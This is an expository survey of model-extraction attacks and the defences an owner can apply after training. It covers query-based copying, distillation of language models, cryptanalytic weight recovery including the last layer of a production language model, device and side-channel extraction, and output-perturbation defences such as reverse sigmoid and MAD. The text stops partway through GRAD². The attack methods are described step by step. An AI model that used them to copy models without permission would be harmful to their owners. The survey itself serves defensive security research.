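# Changing a trained model's outputs, weights or architecture to hinder extraction

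## What model extraction is and what an owner can change after training

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers, or recovering its weights or architecture, without the owner's permission. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model computes, and the architecture is the arrangement of its layers. Owners often keep both secret and sell access through an API, which takes a customer's input and returns the model's answer. They keep them secret because training requires expensive data, computing time and expertise, and because anyone with a copy can search it in private for inputs that fool the original.

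After training, an owner can change a model's outputs, weights or layers. A post-hoc defence is such a change, made before any attack to make extraction harder or the attacker's copy worse. Its value depends on how much it degrades the copy and how much worse it makes the model for honest users.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave the problem its present form in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, which describes attacks on the commercial prediction services of Amazon and BigML. Their simplest attack copies a logistic regression, which turns an input x with d features into a confidence value 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where the d weights w and the offset β are secret. The logarithm of the odds is w·x + β, which is linear in the unknowns, so an attacker can find them by making d + 1 random queries and solving the resulting equations. The researchers reproduced a digit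 classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree for credit data on BigML with 1,150 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts. Withholding the confidence values made such attacks take up to 100 times as many queries but did not stop them.

Researchers now use "model extraction" for three threats, and a defence against one may not protect against another. An attacker can train a copy on the model's answers. If the answers are detailed enough, an attacker can sometimes calculate exact weights or layer sizes. An attacker who has the device the model runs on can try to read the model from the device's files or electronics.

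### Training a copy on the answers

Most research concerns this threat. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counted 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. Typically, the attacker collects inputs, sends each one to the protected model, records its output, and trains a new model on the resulting pairs. The inputs may come from the same source as the owner's training data, from a related or unrelated collection, or from a generator. The protected model may return a hard label, which is only the top class, or a probability vector, which gives each class a score, with the scores summing to one.

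An attacker can need very few queries. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier of street-view house numbers with 97.4% accuracy. Their copy reached 95.8% using answers to only 250 queries, plus a large stock of unlabelled images from the owner's training set.

Extraction uses the same training step as distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's outputs, often to get a smaller and cheaper one, but it is done without the owner's permission. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for systems that write text. The attacker designs prompts, records the responses and trains on the pairs, for instance by fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model. AI companies reported large distillation campaigns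 of this sort in 2026.

To see how an owner might interfere, it helps to follow a single answer through the training step. For a given input the copy computes one raw score per class, called a logit and written zᵢ. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The attacker compares q with the vector p that the API returned, usually by the cross-entropy loss H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ. Inserting the softmax gives H = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ, because the pᵢ sum to one. Differentiating with respect to a single logit leaves

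∂H/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

or predicted minus supplied probability. Training adjusts the copy's weights so as to move each logit against its gradient. Where the copy's probability is too low, the gradient is negative and the logit rises; where it is too high, the logit falls. The loss reaches its minimum when q equals p.

Suppose the protected model's true output for an image is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the copy, early in training, predicts one third for each class. The owner returns (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) instead of the true output.

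| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's prediction | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| True output | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient from the true output | −0.37 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Altered output | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Gradient from the altered output | −0.17 | 0.28 | −0.12 |

Class A still has the highest probability, so a customer who wants only the label loses nothing. The L1 distance between the two vectors (the sum of the absolute differences) is 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.7, out of a maximum of 2. The change also flips the sign of the attacker's third gradient, so training on the altered output raises the copy's score for class C, whereas training on the true output would lower it.

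The altered answer still helps the attacker. A small step along the altered gradient reduces the copy's error against the true output by about a third as much as an equally scaled step along the true gradient would. If the copy eventually fits the altered vector exactly, it will correctly name class A for this image. An attacker who keeps only the top class avoids the distortion entirely. Any serious damage must therefore come from many such errors combining in the copy's weights and affecting its outputs on other inputs. The size of that effect cannot be calculated from one query.

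Generating text is also a form of classification, because a language model repeatedly chooses the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from a vocabulary that may hold 100,000 entries. If the API returns only text, the output at each position is equivalent to a vector with a one for the chosen token and a zero for every other. The owner then has no scores to distort and can only change the words.

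### Calculating weights from the answers

Attackers who want the weights themselves treat the model like a cipher to be broken. They cannot recover the exact weights, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. In many networks, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. Attackers therefore usually aim for an equivalent network, which *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines as one that gives the same output as the original on every input. An API reveals the most about the weights when it returns the raw output and the least when it returns only the top label.

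The standard attacks work on networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, whose slope changes exactly where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker searches for those points, measures the change of slope in many directions, and solves for the neuron's incoming weights. A separate test determines the overall sign of those weights. Once the first layer is known, the attacker strips it away and repeats the procedure on the next.

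Until recently, almost all of these attacks assumed that the attacker knew the number and size of the layers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement for fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole preceding layer. They guess a layer's width, starting from one neuron, and run part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is too large, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each excess neuron. Keeping the architecture secret is therefore weak protection for networks of this type.

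Commercial language models are much harder targets. They take tokens as input rather than continuous numbers, contain components that these methods cannot handle, return answers of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) nevertheless recovered one part, the last layer. This layer multiplies the hidden state, an internal vector of a few thousand numbers, by a matrix to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting logit vectors can vary in only as many independent directions as the hidden state has entries, however large the vocabulary is. The researchers counted these directions by collecting logit vectors until new ones were combinations of old ones. Further linear algebra gave them the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

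"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and found that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also recovered the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the paper estimates that extracting that model's full last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then modified their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

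The method may not extend to earlier layers. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy network and showed that 87.5% of the parameters in one matrix beneath the last layer could change freely without affecting the outputs, so no number of queries could determine their values. Khilar leaves open whether a comparable result holds for realistic architectures.

### Reading a model off a device

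Many models run on phones, cameras and vehicles, where the attacker may own the hardware. The easiest way to extract such a model is to copy its file. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android applications. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports Sun and colleagues' finding that 41% of applications with machine learning did not protect their models, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of those that did. According to *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Apple devices also ship with hundreds of models in their operating systems that sort messages, rank contacts and analyse photographs, and researchers can obtain them from firmware images or a jailbroken device.

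An attacker who cannot get the model file can instead measure the chip that runs it. Side-channel attacks infer secret numbers from power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing. *Kraken* (2026) extends electromagnetic measurement to a language model, observed from a distance. But recovering a whole network is difficult. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free readings of power consumption. The attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to extract an AES cipher key, but 5,000 to build a working approximation of an eight-layer image network and 20,000 for an eleven-layer one. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million. Exact recovery of all the weights in a realistic setting remains an open problem, but many attackers need only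 an approximate copy, which is much easier to obtain.

None of these routes uses the API, so distorting the API's answers does not block them. Changes to the stored weights or layers are the only post-hoc defences that could help, alongside encryption and protected hardware.

### Where post-hoc defences stand among the others

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of attacks and defences, divides defences first by timing. Reactive defences detect an attack under way or establish ownership afterwards. They include monitors, which look for suspicious patterns in a customer's queries, and watermarks, hidden behaviours that pass into a copy and let the owner recognise it. Proactive defences aim to prevent extraction or reduce the value of what the attacker obtains.

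A monitor or a watermark gives the owner information, but it makes a copy worse only if the owner acts on that information, for example by closing the account or switching to altered answers.

As the survey points out, that combination is attractive because proactive measures usually harm legitimate users too, and a monitor could confine those measures to suspicious accounts. The categories also overlap in some cases. The watermarking scheme DAWN returns false answers to a small number of queries, so it changes outputs as a post-hoc defence does. But it does this to mark the copy, and it leaves nearly all of the attacker's training data intact.

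Within the proactive group, the survey separates owners who can still influence training from those who have a finished model. Owners who can influence training might train from scratch instead of using public pre-trained weights that the attacker could also use, or train several models that disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Owners with a finished model can intervene in four places.

| Place | Example of a change | Possible cost to honest users | Threat it chiefly addresses |
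|---|---|---|---|
| Returned scores | Shift probability among the classes, or return fewer scores | Misleading or missing confidence values | Training a copy; calculating weights |
| Generated text | Reword answers, or shorten the reasoning trace (the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer) | Worse or less informative text | Training a copy |
| Weights | Retrain part of the model so that its outputs teach badly | Lower accuracy, altered scores | Training a copy |
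| Layers | Add neurons or layers whose effects cancel out | Slower answers, more memory | Calculating weights; reading a device |

An owner can also alter the input before it reaches the model, for example by adding noise to unimportant parts of an image. The attacker sees the effect in the model's answer, so this counts as changing the output.

Where the owner makes a change influences who can undo it and which customers it affects. Altering the output scores leaves the model itself intact, and the owner can switch the alteration off for trusted customers. Retraining the weights affects every customer who uses that version of the model. Adding layers whose effects cancel exactly changes no answers, so it does not harm honest users but also gives no protection against an attacker who only trains on the answers.

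### Measuring the cost and the effect

Utility loss is the harm a defence does to honest users through lost accuracy, distorted scores, worse text, delay or withheld information. No single number measures all of these. In the example above, accuracy doesn't fall, but the score of class C rises from 10% to 45%, so a customer who sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer would now send this one. Researchers usually limit such distortion with a perturbation budget, the largest distance they allow between the true output and the altered one. The L1 distance in the example is 0.7, so a budget of 0.5 would have ruled out that output. Budgets can be compared only in the same unit. Tramèr and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, so the same change measures 0.35.

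The two main measures of an attacker's success are the copy's accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the copy's top class is correct. Fidelity is the share for which the copy's top class matches the protected model's, even if that class is wrong. Attackers who plan to fool the protected model sometimes care more about transferability, the share of deceptive inputs built using the copy that also fool the protected model.

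Accuracy and fidelity can diverge because models make mistakes. Suppose that the protected model and the copy each classify 90 of 100 test images correctly. If they give the same wrong labels to the same ten images, fidelity is 100%. If they fail on entirely different images, they agree on only 80, so fidelity is 80% even though accuracy is still 90%. A copy with perfect fidelity has to reproduce the original's errors, whereas a copy built for accuracy should avoid them, so Jagielski and colleagues treat the two as conflicting goals. Accuracy is what a competitor needs from a free substitute, while an attacker who wants to test attacks on the copy before using them on the original needs fidelity.

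In practice, copies reproduce a model's correct answers more readily than its mistakes. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tried 180 attack configurations against each of three image classifiers, using only hard labels, and found that imitation was markedly better on inputs the protected model had classified correctly. An accurate model is therefore easier to copy faithfully than a poor one. A drop in fidelity may also include cases where the copy does not repeat the model's error, which does not hurt someone who wants a working classifier.

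Copy degradation is the difference in accuracy or fidelity between a copy made from the defended model and one made from the undefended model. The comparison is fair only if the attacker has the same inputs, number of queries and training method in both cases. The baseline is the undefended copy's score, which is seldom 100%. On a data set of clothing images, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the owner's exact training set and still measured a fidelity of only about 93.4%, because random choices during training make even identically trained models differ. Fixing those random choices raised the figure only to 93.7%. A defense that reduced fidelity to 93% on that data set would therefore have achieved almost nothing.

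A copy's accuracy should also be compared with a lower reference point, the accuracy the attacker could have reached without any queries. In another experiment by the same researchers, the protected model had learned from a billion private images, and the attacker held part of a public collection. A model trained on the protected model's answers reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for one trained in the same way on the collection's own public labels. Extraction therefore gained only two percentage points for an attacker who already had those labels, and a defence that lowered the copy's accuracy by two points would have removed the whole benefit. An attacker with unlabelled images and no other source of labels would still find a copy two points less accurate well worth having.

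## What can be proved about noisy or reduced answers

An owner can spoil an attacker's training data by adding random errors to the answers or by withholding part of them. Researchers have proved limits on both approaches, mostly for simple classifiers.

### Averaging away random errors

Suppose a two-class service returns the wrong label 20% of the time and draws a fresh error for every request. An attacker sends the same input five times and keeps the majority label. That label is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are wrong, which happens with probability

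10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Five requests therefore cut the error rate from 20% to about 5.8%, and eleven cut it to 1.2%. An honest customer who asks once still gets a wrong answer one time in five.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose that an attacker could copy the undefended model with q queries, and that the defended service answers each input wrongly with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half. By repeating queries and taking majorities, the attacker can make an equally good copy with

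q × 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ)

queries, where δ is the additional risk of failure the attacker accepts. The cost soars as ρ approaches one half, but by then the labels are useless to honest customers too. The proof assumes that errors are independent from one request to the next and that the attacker may submit any input.

In practice, the attack can take far fewer queries than the formula suggests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted a linear classifier with 64 features using 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. When the service flipped 40% of its labels, an algorithm designed for noisy answers needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65, whereas the formula would allow about two million queries with δ at 1%.

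An owner can store the first answer to each input and return it every time, so that repeating a query reveals nothing new. Uniform noise still doesn't prevent extraction, because a copy trained on many different inputs averages the errors across them. Suppose the owner flips each label with probability c, below one half. A candidate copy mismatches the noisy label with probability c where it agrees with the protected model, and with the larger probability 1 − c where it disagrees. Every disagreement raises the expected training error, so the protected model itself has the lowest. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) concludes that an attacker who minimises this error recovers the model exactly, in the limit of unlimited data and provided the attacker's family of models includes the original.

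Noise that depends on the input is harder to remove. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a scheme by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues in which the owner learns a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one for each query. The classifiers mostly agree far from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. They disagree close to it, and the returned label there is wrong about half the time. The most efficient attacks, which concentrate their queries near the boundary, failed.

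A cruder attack succeeded by sending random inputs, multiplying each one by its returned label (+1 or −1) and averaging the results. The errors cancel in every direction except that of the secret weights, so the average points in that direction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this works when the owner draws the classifiers from a symmetric Gaussian distribution. About 10,000 queries brought the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors, each scaled to length one, down to roughly 0.1, and about ten million brought it to 0.001. At $0.0001 per query, the rough copy would cost $1 and the precise one $1,000. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that preventing extraction may require sacrificing accuracy.

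### Noise near the decision boundary

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, also concentrate the noise near the boundary, and attach a formal guarantee to it. Their boundary differentially private layer processes the output of a finished two-class model. The owner chooses a distance Δ, and all inputs closer than Δ to the decision boundary form a sensitive zone. To test whether an input lies in the zone, the layer raises and lowers each feature by Δ and runs the model on every altered version. If any of them changes the label, the input counts as sensitive. Inputs outside the zone get their true label. Inside it, the layer keeps the true label with probability

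p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and flips it otherwise. The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, which Zheng and colleagues adapted from differential privacy, a method for limiting what published results reveal about any one person's data. Take two inputs in the zone and their two noisy labels. The odds that the true labels are the same rather than different must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 1 the odds can reach 2.7 to 1, and the formula gives a flip rate of 16%. At ε = 0.01 the odds are almost even and the flip rate is 46%.

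The definition limits what an attacker can learn from two answers, not from thousands combined, so it does not support Zheng and colleagues' claim that an attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone however many queries they send. As long as the flip rate stays below one half, the argument about averaging across different inputs still applies. The layer also leaves answers outside the zone unchanged, so a copy can match all of them. The zone test is slow because it can require two extra runs of the model per feature, or up to 226 for the 113-feature mushroom data in their experiments and 6,144 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

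Averaging fails completely only when each label in the zone is decided by a fair coin toss. Xian and colleagues worked out how often customers and the attacker would then be wrong. Suppose 20% of queries fall in the zone. Honest customers get wrong answers to half of those, or 10% of all queries. The attacker can't tell the protected model from one that gives the opposite label throughout the zone, since both fit the noisy answers equally well. Choosing between them at random produces either an exact copy or one that is wrong on 20% of inputs, so the attacker's average error is also 10%. The theorem assumes that the attacker's family of models includes this opposite model, and that the attacker has no other reason to reject it, such as an implausibly jagged boundary.

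Xian and colleagues compared this prediction with results that Zheng and colleagues reported at ε = 0.01. With 1,000 attack queries, about 90% of the returned answers were true and the copies had a fidelity of about 62%. As the number of queries rose to 20,000, both figures moved towards 80%.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, attacked the layer by duplicating queries. For a linear model with n features, their attacker prepares n + 1 independent queries, sends each one repeatedly, averages the noisy results and solves the resulting equations. The attacker doubles the number of repeats until the average is precise enough. For other models, the attacker trains a copy on the averaged answers. On four small data sets, the fidelity of the copied logistic regressions and neural networks stayed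 above 80%, close to that of copies made without a defence.

Two details weaken this result. Yan and colleagues set ε to 1, where the layer flips only 16% of the labels in the zone and a majority of five answers is wrong about 3% of the time. They also do not mention that the original layer stores its answers and returns the same one whenever an input recurs, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an identical query. A survey, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), accordingly describes the attack as defeating the layer "without caching". But stored answers protect only against identical inputs, so an attacker could get a newly randomized answer by changing a feature in its tenth decimal place, unless the owner rounds inputs first.

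As a replacement, Yan and colleagues proposed noise that grows as an attack proceeds. A monitor compares a customer's queries and answers with the training data to estimate how much of that data's information has leaked, and the service lowers ε as the estimate rises. Under heavy duplication, this held the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%, while the protected model's accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings. The monitor can lag behind the attack. On a spam classifier, it estimated 61% extraction when the copy already agreed with the original on 70% of inputs. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence mainly slows extraction, and they leave attackers who spread queries over several accounts to other measures.

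### Choosing the noise by optimisation

Both the zone and the flip rate above are the owner's choices. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Information Laundering for Model Privacy*, instead derive the noise from an explicit trade-off. The owner may replace the customer's input X with a random variant X̃ before running the model, and may replace the model's answer Ỹ with another answer Y before returning it. The best random replacements minimise

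average KL divergence + β₁ I(X; X̃) + β₂ I(Y; Ỹ)

The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of returned answers departs from the original model's, and it represents harm to customers. The I terms are mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and they represent what leaks through the altered input and output. The service returns unaltered answers when both β values are zero, and the answers become unrelated to the questions as these values grow.

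Wang and colleagues derive equations that the best solution must satisfy and an algorithm that converges to a solution, though possibly not the best one. The algorithm does find the best solution if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the owner alters only its output. That solution is a table giving, for each true class, the probability of returning every class. As with any random noise, an attacker can find the true class by repeating a query if that class is still the most frequent answer, unless the owner stores answers.

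The minimised quantity also doesn't measure how much worse the attacker's copy becomes. Wang and colleagues leave open how limits on mutual information affect how quickly an attacker learns a particular kind of model. Their experiment, which altered the answers of a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into four topics, suggests that the trade-off can be poor. At the mildest setting, the service's accuracy fell from 79% to 64%, a loss of 15 points for customers. A classifier retrained on the altered answers still agreed with the original on 86% of test posts, so the attacker lost 14 points of fidelity. Wang and colleagues call that agreement "utility" and the service's accuracy "leakage", but an owner worried about copying would want to swap the two labels. The later defence ModelGuard applies information theory to probability vectors instead.

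### What an intact top answer gives away

Averaging is no use against an owner who adds no randomness and instead computes one fixed distortion for each input. Many such defences change the scores but keep the top class correct so that customers lose less. A general argument holds that they must still supply usable training data. It rests on five premises:

1. The defended service returns the same top answer as the undefended one.
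2. The attacker can discard the rest of the response.
3. The attacker can afford enough queries.
4. The attacker has inputs that cover the task.
5. The top answer carries most of the skill worth copying.

The defence guarantees that the top answer is intact, and an attacker can always discard the scores. Therefore, no distortion of the scores can leave a well-informed attacker worse off than a service that returns only hard labels would. How good a copy the attacker can make from hard labels depends on the other premises.

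Copying a small model through queries costs little. An attacker who copies a linear classifier using random inputs must roughly double the number of queries to halve the copy's error, but one who chooses each input based on earlier answers needs only a fixed number of extra queries for each halving. Decision trees take more queries. Using labels alone, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 244,188 queries to copy a tree that predicts income from census data, about 13 times as many as an attack that also learned which branch of the tree each query had reached. At $0.0001 per query, that is still only about $24, and the copy was 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the original. An owner could raise the price per query, but that would also raise it for honest customers.

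*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) disputes the impression that a few queries are generally enough to copy a model. It attributes most of the reported success to data that the attackers already had. For instance, the 250-query copy of the house-number classifier also used the owner's unlabelled images. The paper also notes that research on active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to have labelled, reports weaker results in comparable settings.

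That objection also applies to the coverage of inputs. Standard learning theory guarantees accuracy only on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used invented inputs instead of real data, and statistical tests confirmed that these did not resemble the original training data. Invented inputs work for a linear classifier because the same flat boundary classifies every possible input. An attacker who wants to copy a model for rare medical scans but has no scans may learn little from its answers to random pixels. The owner could refuse unusual inputs, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that honest customers sometimes send them too.

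The premise about skill is safest for classification, where the label is the whole product, though a label from ten equally likely classes conveys only about 3.3 bits of information. The premise is much weaker when a short answer ends a long piece of work. The final answer to a mathematics problem shows almost nothing of the method, so an owner who returns only that number can serve some customers fully while giving an attacker much less to imitate. An attacker can still use the number to check a copy's own attempts, but this helps only if the copy sometimes reaches the right answer. None of these theorems measures how much skill a final answer transfers.

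### Large networks and free text

Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave deep networks as an open problem, because working out which candidate models each answer rules out is very complicated. General bounds on the number of queries exist, but they grow with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. This is so high for large networks that the bounds are little help in assessing attacks that succeed with far fewer queries. The zone test of Zheng and colleagues is exact only if the owner measures distance by adding up the changes in each feature and the boundary is nearly flat across the zone. Otherwise it can miss sensitive inputs.

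These results apply even less well to free text. Majority voting works for a short final answer, but two correct essays rarely share a sentence, so voting cannot identify a single correct response. The table of Wang and colleagues would need a row for every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ responses of twenty tokens. The argument from the intact top answer also loses its force, because an owner can reword or shorten a response in many ways without making it wrong. Whether a copy learns less from the changed response has to be tested by experiment.

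## Experiments that alter a classifier's probability scores

Most experiments on post-hoc defences concern classifiers that return probability vectors. The defences' inventors ran most of the experiments below, which date from 2016 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards. The results are a historical record and can't be used to predict how the same defences would perform against today's attackers.

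### Rounding the scores or leaving them out

The simplest change is to round the scores. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by repeating their equation-solving attack on softmax models, which extend logistic regression to several classes. They rounded every score to between two and five decimal places. Rounding to four or five places had no effect on the attack, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less exact, but still far better than copies made from labels alone.

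Decision trees were more sensitive to rounding. The attack uses the confidence value to identify which leaf (end point) of the tree a query has reached, and rounding can give different leaves the same value. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the trees, but on two of them it worked as well as before until the scores were rounded to two places.

An owner can also return only the k highest scores. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) noted that OpenAI's API at the time returned the top 2% of scores and AI21 Studio, another language-model service, returned the top 0.03%. They objected that this withholds information honest customers could use, such as how uncertain the model is.

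The most extreme alteration is to return only the label. If the top class has score p, this is equivalent to raising that score to 1 and the others to 0, which changes the vector by an L1 distance of 2(1 − p). Customers therefore lose the most information on inputs the classifier is least confident about. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy small neural networks from labels with about 99% fidelity, using 108,200 queries on average, or 100 per model parameter.

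An attacker can make a useful copy of a large image network, which has millions of parameters, with fewer than 100 queries per parameter. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) sent a classifier photographs unrelated to its training data and trained a copy on the outputs. They made a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service for as little as $30. Their method, the Knockoff attack, became the usual test for later defences.

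Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) also measured how much hiding the scores hinders this attack, and *Prediction Poisoning* reports that the effect depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, a copy trained on labels alone was 0.2 percentage points less accurate than one trained on full scores. On CUB200, which has photographs of 200 bird species, the loss was as large as 23.4 points. Scores probably matter more there because they show which similar species the model tends to confuse.

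### The reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, wanted customers to keep some scores while attackers gained nothing from them. They add a final layer to the finished model, which changes each score y to

ŷ = α [y − β (s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − ½)]

Here s is the sigmoid function, s(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), and its inverse, s⁻¹(y) = log(y/(1 − y)), turns a probability into a kind of logit. The owner chooses β, which sets the strength of the distortion, and γ, which sets its shape. The factor α rescales the results so they sum to one. The subtracted term is positive for scores above one half and negative for scores below it, so the layer lowers high scores and raises low ones.

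The layer also maps different scores to the same value. In a two-class service with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, true scores of 80% and 98.8% both become 66.7%, so an attacker who receives 66.7% cannot tell which score produced it. With K classes, up to 2^K different sets of true scores can produce the same output.

The layer usually keeps the same top class, but not always. With the same settings and more classes, a true score of almost zero becomes 0.40 before rescaling, while a true score of 0.30 becomes only 0.38. If no class has a true score above 0.30, the layer can rank a class with a true score near zero first. This probably explains why the defended model gave the original label for only 85% of CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy fell by only two points, presumably because many of the changed labels were already wrong. On the other five data sets, the defended model's labels matched the originals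 at least 99% of the time.

In the main test, the attacker had unlabelled examples from the same source as the owner's training data and sent 19,200 queries.

| Data set | Protected model's accuracy, before and after | Copy's fidelity without the defence | Copy's fidelity with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99% → 99% | 93% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% → 73% | 82% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 43% → 43% | 48% | 2% |
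| Film reviews (IMDB) | 81% → 81% | 84% | 60% |

Random noise that kept the classes in their original order was less consistent. It cut fidelity to 46% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 95% on clothing images, the same as without a defence.

Lee and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the reverse sigmoid. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who built the same layer into the copy reached a fidelity of only 10%, and one who trained a separate network to reverse the distortion reached 22%. But an attacker who kept only the top class reached 78%, close to the 82% without a defence. This attacker needed 19,200 queries, four times the 4,800 needed to reach the same fidelity with full scores from the undefended model.

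Returning labels alone gives much the same protection as the reverse sigmoid, whose advantage is that customers still receive scores. However, these scores were poor. On the digits, the returned and true score vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.41, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. Orekondy and colleagues later found that at an L1 distance of 1, the returned digit scores had an average entropy of 3.02 bits. Ten equal scores would have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so customers learned little beyond the label.

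### Turning the copy's training direction

The reverse sigmoid alters every answer with the same formula, regardless of what the copy would learn from it. Maximising Angular Deviation (MAD), a defence by Orekondy and colleagues, instead calculates which altered answer would most disturb the copy's training.

Each answer moves the copy's weights in some direction. To describe it, let G be a matrix, called a Jacobian, with one row per class. Each row is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the logarithm of the copy's probability for that class fastest. Training on the true output y moves the weights along Gᵀy, which is the sum of the rows weighted by their scores. Training on an altered output ỹ moves them along Gᵀỹ. MAD looks for the ỹ that maximises

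‖Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The altered output must still be a valid probability vector and must stay within a perturbation budget ε.

The owner can't see the copy's weights, so they compute G from a stand-in model. Orekondy and colleagues compared stand-ins trained to roughly 25%, 50% and 75% accuracy with an untrained one that had random weights. The untrained one worked best, and they conjecture that a model with large errors provides more useful gradients.

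Finding the best ỹ exactly is difficult, so MAD searches only the outputs that assign 100% probability to a single class and picks the one with the largest angle, y*. It then returns the mixture (1 − α)y + αy*, with α as large as the budget allows. A variant, MAD-argmax, searches only outputs in which the original top class still ranks first.

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four attacks, each using 50,000 queries. On handwritten digits, MAD cut the accuracy of the copy made by the Knockoff attack from 99.1% to 69.8%, while accuracy for customers fell by less than one point. On bird images, it cut the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9%, while accuracy for customers fell by two points. Returning only labels reduced the bird copy's accuracy about as much without introducing any wrong labels, but it gave customers no probability scores.

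MAD distorted the scores less than the reverse sigmoid did, needing an L1 distance of 0.95 rather than about 1.5 to bring the digit copy below 80%. But 0.95 is nearly half the maximum of 2. In a CIFAR-10 test where the defender knew the copy's exact weights, a budget of about 1 turned the training direction by only 24.9° on average. A short step in the turned direction still makes 91% as much progress as an equally long step in the true one, since cos 24.9° ≈ 0.91. The average angle passed 90°, the point beyond which training makes the copy worse, only at the maximum budget.

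MAD-argmax never changes the top class, so it is also vulnerable to attackers who use only the labels, and one such attacker recovered up to all of the original accuracy. Unrestricted MAD lowered the accuracy of such an attacker's model by nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 because it changes some of the labels, but it also gives honest customers wrong labels.

MAD is also slow because building G takes a separate backward pass through the stand-in for each class. Orekondy and colleagues found that it raised the time per query from 2 to 9 milliseconds for a model with ten classes, and from 5 to 816 milliseconds for one with 256.

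### Pushing the copy in a chosen direction

Mazeika and colleagues replaced the angle with a quantity that is easier to maximise. Their defence, GRAD², starts from a chosen direction z in the space of the copy's weights and looks for the output that pushes the copy furthest along it:

maximise (Gᵀỹ)·z, subject to ỹᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ ỹᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε

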